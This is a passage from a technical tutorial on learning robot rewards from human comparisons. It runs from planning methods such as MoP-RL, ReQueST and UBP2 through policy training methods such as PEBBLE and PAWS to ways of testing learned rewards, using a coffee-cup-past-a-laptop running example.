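The two elites are 0.5 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.1, compared with 0.28 for the original five. The second round uses the same spacing pattern, shrunk to this new spread, and tries 0.46, 0.53, 0.60, 0.67 and 0.74. The best two are 0.53 and 0.60, and their mean is about 0.56, where the learned return peaks.

The first round happened to end at the width the careful person likes best, worth 1.048. The second round moved the plan to a path worth 1.047, because the planner maximises the learned return and the learned weights are slightly off. The loss is trivial here, but more searching would not correct it.

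Only better weights can do that. The feedback so far has increased the planned width from about 0.34 to 0.56, which raises its value to the careful person from 0.99 to 1.05.

Replanning protects against errors in the dynamics model. If the arm always swung out 20 percent less than the model predicts, then without replanning it would take a detour of 0.45, worth 1.03. With replanning, the program detects partway that the arm is too close to the laptop and steers it outwards. If someone moves the laptop, the program recalculates the clearance and finds a new path with the same weights, which a robot that only copied the demonstration couldn't do.

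### Learning the dynamics too

Avaei and colleagues could assume that the arm would follow the planned path. Liu and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2023 method, MoP-RL, and trained a neural network to predict the next state from recorded transitions. In a simple maze, they collected the recordings by taking random actions. In harder tasks, random actions explore too little, so they trained an agent to seek out unfamiliar states. The agent received a bonus in states where a second network, trained on the states the agent had already visited, made large prediction errors.

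The learned dynamics model can replace the real robot in two other parts of the procedure. One is learning an initial reward from demonstrations. MoP-RL ranks noisy imitations of the demonstrations, as D-REX does, but generates them only inside the dynamics model, so the robot doesn't have to perform deliberately bad movements. MoP-RL also ranks the original demonstrations above all the imitations.

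MoP-RL also uses planning to find questions for the person. The cross-entropy method generates many candidate trajectories while it searches for a plan. MoP-RL saves some of these at a random moment in each attempt and asks the person to compare the pairs with the highest information gain. It saves candidates from every round of the search, because those from the last round are often too similar to compare. The late candidates are still useful because they show which behavior the current reward model rates most highly. If the person dislikes that behavior, they can correct the model before the robot does much of it.

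Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a 2021 method that trains a policy by trial and error without a dynamics model. The table shows results for a maze in which the agent knows its coordinates. Every method received 60 simulated answers, and each success rate comes from 16 test runs.

| Method | Trials while learning the reward | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 50 | 6 |
| PEBBLE | 100 | 81 |
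| PEBBLE | 200 | 100 |
| MoP-RL | 18 | 0 |
| MoP-RL | 24 | 56 |
| MoP-RL | 30 | 100 |
| MoP-RL with two demonstrations | 18 | 100 |

These counts leave out the trajectories collected before any feedback, which were 1,000 for MoP-RL to learn the dynamics and 150 for PEBBLE's initial exploration. With these included, MoP-RL used 1,030 trajectories to reach 100 percent without demonstrations, and PEBBLE used 350. MoP-RL's dynamics model doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so it can be reused when several people teach the same robot. If PEBBLE started afresh for each person, MoP-RL would need fewer trajectories overall from the fourth person onwards. If PEBBLE could reuse its exploration too, the two would need the same number at five people.

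When the agent saw only an image of the maze, MoP-RL did better than PEBBLE even when all trajectories are counted. With 1,000 answers and 2,800 trajectories, it succeeded in 25 percent of test runs, or 69 percent with ten demonstrations. PEBBLE never succeeded, even with 8,300 trajectories. But the PEBBLE paper had tested reward learning only on low-dimensional tasks, and Liu and colleagues had to adapt the method to images. In a third task, a simulated arm had to scratch a person's itch without pressing too hard. MoP-RL scored −26.9 after 8 trials, and PEBBLE scored −46.1 after 100. The 8 trials again exclude the 2,500 trajectories that MoP-RL needed for its dynamics model.

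The simulated labeller made no mistakes and skipped pairs whose returns were too close, so these results don't show how well people would judge the imagined trajectories. People's accuracy depends on how realistic the predictions look.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

MoP-RL still acts in the world while it learns what the person wants. The 2019 paper *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* avoids this with ReQueST, which learns the whole reward from imagined trajectories before the agent acts on it. The user labels each step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, each of which has a fixed reward, and an ensemble of networks learns to predict the labels.

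To find a trajectory τ to ask about, the program maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the trajectory would be and p(τ) is its probability under the learned model of the world. A large λ keeps the trajectory realistic. The program uses four versions of J in turn, which favour

- trajectories on which the networks disagree;
- trajectories with a high predicted reward, which reveal behaviour that the model overrates;
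- trajectories with a low predicted reward, which add examples of unsafe behaviour;
- trajectories unlike any that the user has labelled.

If the reward model has a flaw that a planner would exploit, the exploit tends to appear in one of the imagined high-reward trajectories, and the user can give that trajectory a low rating before deployment.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It always started far from the trap during training but close to it during testing. Agents that learned only from real trajectories did not learn about the trap, so they got caught in it 75 percent of the time and never reached the goal. ReQueST could query any position, learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and produced an agent that never entered the trap.

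The researchers designed this task so that generating trajectories without restriction would help, and the program could generate movements that the dynamics model ruled out. In a car-racing game, where training and test conditions were alike, keeping the trajectories realistic worked best. All the users in these tests were simulated. The method also moves some of the danger to an earlier stage, because the random exploration used to learn the dynamics may enter unsafe states. A designer can at least use the same exploration for many tasks with the same dynamics.

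### Imagined apples and real contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a simulated arena, which the agent saw as first-person video. The task was to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying to avoid the edge, and their recordings trained the dynamics model. Another 10 hours went into feedback on imagined clips. The contractors drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was, from −1 to 1, instead of labelling steps or comparing clips. They first did this for 500 clips of random behaviour, then for 200 clips that the program had optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward.

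The agent then used a simple form of model predictive control without the cross-entropy method. It imagined 128 random trajectories of 100 steps, chose the one with the highest return, carried out its first 50 actions and planned again.

The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that learned by trial and error from the true reward ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Removing the recordings that contained these mistakes didn't significantly change the final agent's safety, so the dynamics model didn't need examples of falling.

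The agent's performance depended heavily on the type of feedback. With the three labels from the 2019 paper, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten. A feedback curve that rises as the agent gets closer to an apple gives the reward model something to learn from in nearly every clip. But it also makes standing beside an apple the highest-reward behaviour, so Rahtz and colleagues had to add a hand-written bonus for when a nearby apple disappears. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can convey the whole task through feedback on imagined clips.

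ReQueST needs warning signs, such as the states near an edge that people can mark as bad so that an agent learns to keep away. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation changes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest learning the dynamics with plastic cups first, in the hope that the model carries over. For the coffee and the laptop, a designer could collect the first recordings with an empty cup and a cardboard box, although an empty cup wouldn't teach the model how coffee sloshes.

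### Planning towards the unknown

UBP2, the 2026 method by Nabail and colleagues, needs no recordings or demonstrations at the start. The robot learns the dynamics, the reward and a value function together as it acts, with an ensemble of networks for each. Its planner maximises

Σ γᵗ [r(ŝₜ, aₜ) + λᵣσᵣ + λ_dσ_d] + γᴴ [q(ŝ_H, a_H) + λ_qσ_q]

The sum covers the steps up to the horizon H, and γ, which is slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The value function q estimates the return beyond the horizon. Both r and q are averages over their ensembles. The σ terms measure how uncertain the models are about the reward, the dynamics and the value, and the λ terms, which the program adjusts automatically, weight these uncertainties.

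Because the uncertainty terms have a plus sign, the planner chooses the more uncertain of two trajectories with the same predicted reward. This is called *optimistic* planning. The robot carries out the first action of the plan, then plans again. Once the set number of comparisons has been used, the robot stops planning and follows a policy trained alongside the other models.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten manipulation tasks from Meta-World, a simulated robot-arm benchmark. The figures below are success rates in percent, averaged over tasks and over the course of training, so they reflect how early a method learns as well as how well it performs at the end.

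| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1 |
| Without the reward bonus | 75.5 |
| Without the value bonus | 74.3 |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8 |
| Without optimistic choice of questions | 69.3 |
| Planner without any of the four | 62.6 |
| MRN (no planner) | 61.6 |
| RUNE (no planner) | 60.8 |

A planner without optimism did only slightly better than MRN and RUNE, two methods from 2022 that learn a policy without a dynamics model. Most of the gain therefore came from deciding what to explore and what to ask about. The reward bonus contributed least, 0.6 points on average. Without the bonus, the planner scored 84.5 percent on opening a door, compared with 70.7 with it, and 68.3 percent on opening a drawer, compared with 77.7. Each reduced version had five runs per task, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

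The advantage also varied between tasks. On closing a door, UBP2 scored 97.8 and the planner without optimism scored 95.6. On opening a drawer, they scored 77.7 and 43.7. In the three tasks for which Nabail and colleagues show the effect of the horizon, extending it from 7 to 11 steps improved the results. Longer horizons might have helped further but would have taken much more computation. They tuned the horizon separately for each task, which may not be practical for a designer with one real robot.

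A program answered the comparisons using the true reward, so no person took part. This matters more here than in some other tests because optimism is meant to lead the robot into unfamiliar behaviour, which people may find hard to judge.

### When uncertainty should count for or against a plan

Other planners treat uncertainty the opposite way. Nabail and colleagues cite MOPO, a 2020 method that learns from a fixed set of recordings and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever its dynamics model is uncertain. Which approach is right depends on whether mistakes can still be corrected.

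The earlier shelf example shows the difference. The answers collected under the shelf fit both reward A, which ignores height, and reward B, which favours it. With the shelf gone, carrying the cup over the laptop has a return of 0.60 under A and 1.60 under B, while the middle path has a return of 1.04 under both. If the program assigns A and B equal probability, the path over the laptop has an average return of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.50.

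| Planning rule | Over the laptop | Middle path |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Average plus one standard deviation | 1.60 | 1.04 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 0.60 | 1.04 |

If the person is still available to compare paths, the bonus is useful because it gives a high score to the path over the laptop, and one answer comparing that path with the middle path would nearly decide between rewards A and B. With β = 10, someone with reward A would prefer the path over the laptop only about 1 percent of the time, while someone with reward B would prefer it more than 99 percent of the time. If the person has gone home, the bonus gains nothing and risks the laptop, while a penalty keeps the arm on the middle path. Planning on the average return also sends the coffee over the laptop, so it isn't a safe compromise.

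Even when feedback is available, the program can learn about a path without having the arm carry it out. It can show an imagined clip, as ReQueST does, and use the bonus to choose questions but a penalty to plan the arm's actual movements. UBP2 draws its questions from trajectories the robot has carried out, which is harmless in simulation but would need extra safeguards around hot coffee.

The robot can reduce its uncertainty about the dynamics without a person, by trying an action and recording what happens. A bonus for exploring uncertain dynamics can therefore remain useful after the last comparison, as long as the robot has a safe place to practise. More practice does not reduce uncertainty about the reward unless a person also answers more comparisons.

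An uncertainty penalty works only if the networks in the ensemble make different predictions where the reward is uncertain. If every network has learned reward B, for instance because they were all trained on the same flawed data, they all assign the path over the laptop the same high reward, and the penalty is zero.

### How errors in the dynamics distort the reward

If the program uses its dynamics model to work out what the person saw, errors in the model can make the reward estimate wrong as well as the plan.

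Suppose a balanced person watches the real arm and compares the direct path with the wide path. The program models the wide path with a width of 1, but the arm swings out to only 0.8. For a balanced person, this narrower detour has a reward of 0.933, slightly more than the direct path's 0.92, so with β = 10 they choose it 53 percent of the time. Because the program uses the wrong width, it still counts each answer of "wide" as evidence of about 5 to 1 that the person is careful. With the correct width, the ratio would be only 1.7 to 1.

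Slightly more than half the answers are "wide", so the evidence for the careful weighting keeps growing with more comparisons. After enough answers, the program becomes certain that a balanced person is careful, and so it learns the wrong reward.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses this problem for programs that have to infer the full state from noisy observations. An error in the dynamics model causes errors in the inferred states, then in the trajectory features, and then in the weights. The paper's bound on the error in the weights has one part that shrinks as people answer more comparisons, one that comes from the dynamics model and doesn't shrink with more answers, and one that comes from regularisation.

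They also bound how far the inferred states can drift. If the inexact model adds an error of at most c at each step, the expected error after t steps is at most

c (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α)

The number α must be below 1 and is smaller when the influence of the system's past fades quickly. The error is at most 2c when α = 0.5 and at most 10c when α = 0.9.

This guarantee is unlikely to apply to a precise robot arm. The formula for α has two factors. The first is close to 1 when different starting states lead to clearly different next states, as they do for an arm that moves exactly as commanded. The second is never below 1, and is close to 1 only when the observations contain almost no information about the state. So α will usually be above 1. The errors may still stay small in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

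Showing people imagined clips avoids this distortion, because the person and the reward model judge the same predicted images. People can still judge those images correctly when the prediction is wrong, and the error then appears when the robot acts and the real cup doesn't follow the imagined path. People also can't judge anything the dynamics model leaves out of the images, such as a few drops of spilled coffee. A designer can check for both problems by running some of the planned paths on the real arm, measuring where the arm went, and asking people about the recordings along with the imagined clips.

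## Training a policy on the learned reward

A planner has to search every time it acts, whereas training a policy does the search in advance. Each batch of answers changes the learned reward during training, so behaviour that had a high return earlier may no longer have one.

### How PEBBLE works

Christiano and colleagues handled the changing reward with *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's attempts and then discard them. Outdated rewards do little harm this way, but the agent needs a great many new attempts. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, used *off-policy* learning instead, which stores every step and reuses it. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains a *critic* Q(s, a) to estimate the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For each stored step, it moves Q(s, a) towards

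r(s, a) + γ V(s′)

where s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the estimated return from there, and γ is slightly below 1. It also shifts the policy towards actions with a high Q, with a bonus for keeping the actions varied. The full loop is:

1. Let the agent explore without any feedback, and store what happens.
2. Show a person pairs of clips and record the answers.
3. Refit the reward model.
4. Use the new model to recompute the reward of every stored step.
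5. Train the critic and the policy on the stored steps, collect new ones, and return to step 2 at regular intervals.

The agent explores first because an untrained arm only twitches, which gives a person little basis for choosing between two clips. During exploration, the agent receives a bonus equal to the logarithm of the distance from its current state to the k-th nearest stored state, so it seeks out states unlike those it has already visited.

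Step 4, *relabelling*, keeps the old data usable. Suppose the reward model starts with the hurried weighting and stores a return of 1.00 for the direct cup path and 0.20 for the wide one. The person's answers then move it to the careful weighting, under which the returns are 0.76 and 0.92. Without relabelling, the critic would keep learning from the old returns. Even if half the stored trips for each path had the new returns, the averages would be 0.88 and 0.56, and the direct path would still look better.

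With 1,400 simulated answers, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in simulated walking and running tasks. A version of the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm received up to 2,100 answers but did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. On a four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploring first improved it further.

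Lee and colleagues also answered questions themselves, for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught Hopper to backflip with 50 answers, whereas the 2017 researchers had used 900. With a standard hand-written reward, a two-legged robot got the maximum score by walking on one leg. Lee and colleagues taught it to use both legs with 200 answers.

### Fewer answers since 2021

Later methods mostly keep this loop and try to learn more from each answer. REED (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*) trains part of the reward network to predict the result of each action. This part can learn from every stored step, including the vast majority that nobody has judged, so the answers are needed only to fit a simple final layer.

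The table shows results from an earlier version, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022). A score of 1 means that, averaged over training, the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | With REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
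| Four-legged walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| | 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Arm pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Arm sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

The 2024 paper claims that 50 answers with REED do as well as 500 with existing methods on the three locomotion tasks. In the table, this holds only for four-legged walking, though the scores vary a lot between runs. The arm tasks still need thousands of answers, and a second variant of REED failed on them completely.

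Other work has changed what the agent explores, how questions are chosen and which answers are used. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists RUNE, which rewards the agent for visiting states where the reward networks disagree, QPA, which chooses questions suited to the current policy, and RIME, which filters out answers that look wrong. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) describes a method that gets most of its labels from a cheap vision-language model and uses a more reliable source only when the model is uncertain. This cut labelling costs by 50 to 80 percent on several manipulation tasks.

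Most of these counts come from simulated labellers that read the true reward. *SPEAR* (2026) criticises this as unrealistic, since the method is meant to work without that reward. The counts are more useful for comparing algorithms than for estimating how long a person would need to label the data.

### Credit for single steps

Comparisons constrain the total reward of a clip, but the critic uses the reward of each step. Many combinations of step rewards add up to the same total.

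Suppose each clip shows the arm lifting the cup and then carrying it across the desk. In half the clips it lifts slowly and takes the wide path, and in the rest it lifts fast and takes the direct path. To the person, lifting slowly is worth 0.5 more than lifting fast, and the wide path is worth 1.5 more than the direct one, so the slow, wide clips are better by 2. A reward model that assigns 3 more to the slow lift and 1 less to the wide path also gives those clips 2 more reward, so it predicts the same answers. A policy trained on it would lift slowly and then go straight past the laptop. No clip shows this combination, which is only 0.5 better for the person than the fast, direct clips.

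Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid using the value of any single step. They fit an advantage function to the comparisons, as in the regret model, and add up the advantages in each recorded segment τ to get A(τ). The policy then learns to imitate the segments, with more weight on the better ones, by maximising

Σ exp(A(τ)/λ) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The outer sum runs over segments, the inner sum runs over the steps in each segment, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. In the example above, the policy would learn the slow lift and the wide path together.

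The number λ controls how selective the imitation is. For a careful person and the three cup paths, λ = 0.1 puts about 73 percent of the weight on the middle path, 22 percent on the wide one and 4 percent on the direct one. At λ = 1, the weights are almost equal, which is close to plain imitation. PAWS measures this with the *effective sample size*:

n = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of a segment. Here n is about 1.7 for λ = 0.1 and 3.0 for λ = 1. The designer chooses n as a share of the data, and the program finds the matching λ.

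The main tests used ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Four policies of different skill each supplied an equal share of the data, and a program labelled the pairs using the action probabilities of the best policy. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 46 | 57 |
| Reward learning, then offline reinforcement learning (P-IQL) | 49 | 71 |
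| Preference Transformer | 50 | 74 |
| PAWS | 51 | 78 |
| PAWS's advantage function, used step by step | 40 | 67 |

The last two rows use the same kind of advantage function, so comparing them is the most direct way to see what segment-level updates contribute. In another test, Taranovic and colleagues trained the advantage function on 64-step segments and then shortened the segments used for the policy update. The success rate fell from 78 percent with 64-step segments to 64 percent with 8-step segments.

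With 50 comparisons, PAWS did worse than plain imitation on three of the ten tasks. The paper also says that both versions of PAWS, which use different networks, beat every alternative on all four locomotion tasks, but its table contradicts this. With 50 comparisons on Half-Cheetah, for example, one version earned 810 and plain imitation earned 1,019. The better of the two versions did have the highest average on each of the four tasks.

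Ten people who weren't authors also labelled 50 pairs each for two of the arm tasks. The two versions of PAWS opened a door successfully 82 and 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the best alternative. Their lead at pressing a button was one or two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

These datasets suit PAWS because each policy is about equally skilled throughout a segment. If a segment contains a good lift followed by a spill, PAWS gives both the same weight. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge this and expect single-step weights to work better when good and bad actions alternate at random.

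### Caution with a fixed dataset

PAWS learns *offline*, from recordings alone. In the PEBBLE loop, an agent that overrates an action tries it and stores the result, which a person may then judge. An offline agent can't correct its estimate this way because it never tries the action. A critic's errors also spread, because an inflated value for one state raises the values of all the actions that lead there.

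The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which lowers the estimate where data are scarce. Suppose the recordings contain 100 slow trips with an average estimated return of 0.90 and two fast trips with an average of 1.00. If estimates for single trips have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard errors of the two averages are 0.03 and 0.21. The fast trips have the higher average, but subtracting one standard error gives 0.87 for the slow trips and 0.79 for the fast ones, so a pessimistic method chooses the slow trip.

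The fast trip may really be better, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why choosing by cautious estimates is still worthwhile. The agent's loss then depends only on the uncertainty about the best option, whereas its guarantee when it picks the highest plain estimate depends on the worst error among all the options.

For a sequence of decisions, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding rule, which subtracts a penalty Γ from each estimated action value:

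Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + expected V(s′) − Γ(s, a)

The penalty grows with the uncertainty about that state and action. If the policy trains inside a learned dynamics model, the designer can instead use MOPO's reward penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. PAWS needs no explicit penalty because it only imitates recorded segments.

### What the theory guarantees

Ren and Xie prove a guarantee for a pessimistic algorithm that learns from comparisons of whole trajectories. In each round, the algorithm looks for a reward and a critic that fit the data while making the current policy look as bad as possible relative to the recorded behaviour. It then shifts the policy towards actions that this critic rates highly. With n comparisons of trajectories H steps long, the main part of the bound on the policy's shortfall from the best return grows in proportion to

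H² √(C/n)

Halving the shortfall can therefore take four times as many comparisons. To find the *coverage* C, divide how often the best policy takes an action in a given state by how often the recordings do. C is the largest such ratio over all states and actions. If the best policy always makes a certain turn and only one recording in 50 does, C is at least 50. If no recording does, the bound gives no guarantee.

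The proof also assumes that

- the set of candidate rewards includes the true one;
- the critic can represent the values that arise during training, at least approximately;
- the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model of summed reward, with a known scale;
- all the trajectories are independent attempts by one policy.

The bound also includes factors that depend on the comparison model, which Ren and Xie treat as fixed. These could matter for long tasks, because comparisons give little information about the size of a large difference in return. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the better trajectory changes by about 0.25 per unit of return when the two returns are equal, but by less than 0.00005 when they differ by 10.

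Their H⁴ growth for trajectories with a single noisy score also shows how much harder the credit problem makes learning, because the known lower bound with a reward for every step grows only with H³. The extra factor of H appears even in a task with two actions and deterministic outcomes, so it comes from the missing step rewards alone.

If the label records only whether every step succeeded, the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the paper's worst case with 20 steps, getting the expected shortfall below one eighth takes more than 260,000 trajectories. People who can say how far an attempt got, or which of two failures was better, give the program much more information.

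### Policies without a reward model

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, train the policy directly on the comparisons. They start from the regret model, in which people compare clips by their summed advantages. If the best policy also has to keep its actions varied, with a weight α on variety, its action probabilities satisfy

π\*(a | s) = exp(A\*(s, a)/α)

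so A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s). Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves only action probabilities:

P(first clip) = exp(α Σ log π₁) / [exp(α Σ log π₁) + exp(α Σ log π₂)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities the policy gives to the actions in each clip. The paper also gives later steps less weight. Training is then ordinary supervised learning that makes the actions in the chosen clip more likely relative to those in the rejected one. Direct Preference Optimization, a method for tuning language models, is the special case where each clip is a single step.

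Suppose α = 1, and the policy gives the two actions in the chosen clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 and those in the rejected clip 0.4 and 0.3. The products are 0.30 and 0.12, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.30/0.42, or 71 percent. The policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so it can't add a constant to every advantage, which is the error that could make an arm hold the cup forever.

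The method finds the best policy given unlimited answers that follow the regret model, but many policies fit a limited set of answers equally well. A policy that halves both products, from 0.3 and 0.12 to 0.15 and 0.06, still gives the preferred clip a 71 percent chance of being chosen, but it puts more probability on actions that nobody recorded. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's sum of log probabilities by a number below 1. With 0.5, the chance is 46 percent under the first policy and 38 percent under the second, so training favours the first, which stays closer to the data.

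In six Meta-World tasks with simulated, regret-based answers, the method beat P-IQL on most when the policy received the positions of the arm and objects. With images and one comparison for every two segments, the method performed about as well as P-IQL, but it trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

Results with human answers were mixed. The method scored higher than P-IQL on one hopping dataset (109 to 89) but lower on one walking dataset (48 to 72). Even in these tests, Hejna and colleagues first trained a model on the 100 or 500 human answers and used it to label many more pairs. When Taranovic and colleagues tested the method with only 50 comparisons, it succeeded 43 percent of the time, less often than plain imitation.

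Some preferences don't fit any reward. Suppose a person judges attempts on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Attempt A can beat B on position and stability, B can beat C on position and speed, and C can beat A on speed and stability. No three returns can reproduce this cycle. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a policy that is, on average, at least as preferred as any other. If these three attempts are the only options, that policy picks each a third of the time. The paper proves that, for a broad class of long-running tasks, such a policy needs no memory of past states, though it may have to choose actions at random. Its preferences compare single state-action pairs, so using comparisons of whole clips would bring back the problem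 of assigning credit to individual steps.

A policy can also take a target score as an input, as in *Freeform Preference Learning*. The reward model labels each recorded attempt with a score, and the policy learns which actions go with which scores. The user then asks for a high score. This method doesn't need a critic. A target far above any recorded score may give unpredictable results, and if outcomes are random, the policy may copy attempts that scored well only by luck.

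### The cost of leaving the reward out

A designer can plot a reward model's output over the desk and see that it doesn't change near the laptop. A policy trained directly on comparisons gives only action probabilities. If the robot passes too close to the laptop, those probabilities don't show whether the policy gives clearance too little weight or has learned the wrong movement.

A policy is also harder to reuse than a reward. If the arm gets a new motor, a planner can combine the old reward with a new dynamics model. The logarithm of a policy's action probabilities is an advantage, which depends on the old motor's dynamics, so a planner that used it as a reward would keep favouring movements that suited the old motor. A reward model has the same problem if people compared trajectories by regret.

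### Planning or training a policy

| | Planning | Policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Computation when acting | Many predicted trajectories for each plan | One pass through a network for each action |
| Trials needed | Few for each new reward once a dynamics model exists | Often hundreds or more, unless recordings already exist |
| Horizon | Limited, unless a value function covers the rest | The critic can look far ahead, but its errors build up |
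| After the reward changes | The next plan uses the new reward | The policy needs more training, though relabelling saves old data |
| Errors in the dynamics model | The planner may exploit them, but replanning corrects some | No effect if training uses the real robot, but a policy trained in simulation can learn to exploit them |

Planning can take much more computation than running a policy. The planner in the apple experiment made 256 predictions for every action the agent took, whereas a policy needs one evaluation. A robot that must react a hundred times a second may not have time to search.

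The number of trials needed depends on what the designer already has. MoP-RL, for example, needs few only because it starts with a trained dynamics model, as Nabail and colleagues point out. The critic covers a longer horizon, but it discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for only 37 percent of its value.

Planning is better while a person is still answering questions, because each answer affects the next plan and the person can see the result at once. Once new answers barely change the behaviour, the designer can train a policy for speed, using the planner's recordings as a starting dataset. UBP2 makes a similar switch. A few seconds of planning before each trip are probably enough for carrying a cup past a laptop. If the arm also has to keep the coffee from sloshing, a trained policy is more suitable because the arm needs fast corrections throughout the trip.

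## Testing the reward and recognising failure

A designer needs to test the reward as well as the robot's behaviour. If the robot fails at a task, the reward may be wrong, or the planner or the policy training may have failed to find good behaviour. The robot can also succeed with a wrong reward if the error does no harm in its current surroundings. The tests that take the least effort use only stored answers, and those that take the most need a moving robot and people to watch it.

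### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The designer keeps some comparisons out of training and counts how often the reward model gives the preferred trajectory the higher return. This requires neither a true reward nor a robot.

Suppose a careful person who never makes mistakes compares each pair of the three cup paths. The careful weighting predicts all three answers correctly, the balanced one predicts two and the hurried one predicts one. Accuracy counts every wrongly predicted pair equally, however little the mistake reduces the reward. The balanced weighting therefore scores only 67 percent, even though it leads to a path worth 1.019 to this person, when the best possible is 1.048.

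Real answers are inconsistent, which also limits the score. With β = 10, a careful person picks the wide path over the direct one 83 percent of the time, so even the true reward predicts this answer correctly only 83 percent of the time. The designer can estimate the limit by asking some questions twice, far enough apart that the person has forgotten the first answer. Someone who picks the better path 83 percent of the time gives the same answer twice about 72 percent of the time.

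A more serious limitation of the test is that the held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so they can't show how the model scores behaviour that neither set contains.

### Distance from a known reward

In a simulation, the designer knows the true reward and can compare the learned one with it directly. If both are weighted sums of the same features, the usual measure is *cosine similarity*:

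w · ŵ / (‖w‖ ‖ŵ‖)

Here w and ŵ are the true and learned weights. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The careful weighting has a similarity of 0.96 with the balanced one and 0.60 with the hurried one.

These numbers depend on the units of the features. If the designer records clearance in units a tenth as large, the clearance values become ten times larger and the weights on them ten times smaller, so every return stays the same. The similarity between the careful and hurried weightings still rises from 0.60 to 0.99, even though the hurried one sends the cup straight past the laptop as before. The measure also covers only the listed features, so testing with a simulated person whose reward uses the same list can't reveal a missing feature.

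Neural networks have no short list of weights to compare. For them, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that ignores potential shaping and overall scale, because neither changes which policy is best. The program first converts each reward R into

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

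where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. With discounting, potential shaping adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward. The terms inside the average change by exactly the opposite amount, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same C. The program then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

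The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. *STARC* (2023) notes that it equals half the ordinary distance between the two converted rewards after each is scaled to length 1.

The sample can include transitions that are impossible in the current surroundings. In the earlier shelf example, reward A did not depend on height and reward B increased with it. All the paths have the same start and end, so shaping adds the same amount to each return. Correlating the returns directly therefore gives a simplified version of the measure. On the direct, middle and wide paths, the distance between A and B is 0. Adding the path over the laptop to the sample raises it to 0.89.

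Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the damage from using the wrong reward. If D is the distance between rewards R_A and R_B, the best policy for R_B falls short of the best policy for R_A, as measured by R_A, by at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

K is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the sample. The bound also holds in environments with different dynamics, but it is loose. If every reward is +1 or −1, the expected returns of two policies can't differ by more than 2/(1 − γ), so even with K = 1 the bound gives no information once D reaches 1/8. A large distance also doesn't prove that the behaviour will be bad. For example, if the next state is random whatever the robot does, every policy earns the same expected return.

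Outside simulation, a true reward is rarely available to compare the learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute for the true reward on a large set of human data, or comparing reward models trained in different ways and trusting the largest group that agrees. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models share training data, since they may also share its errors.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

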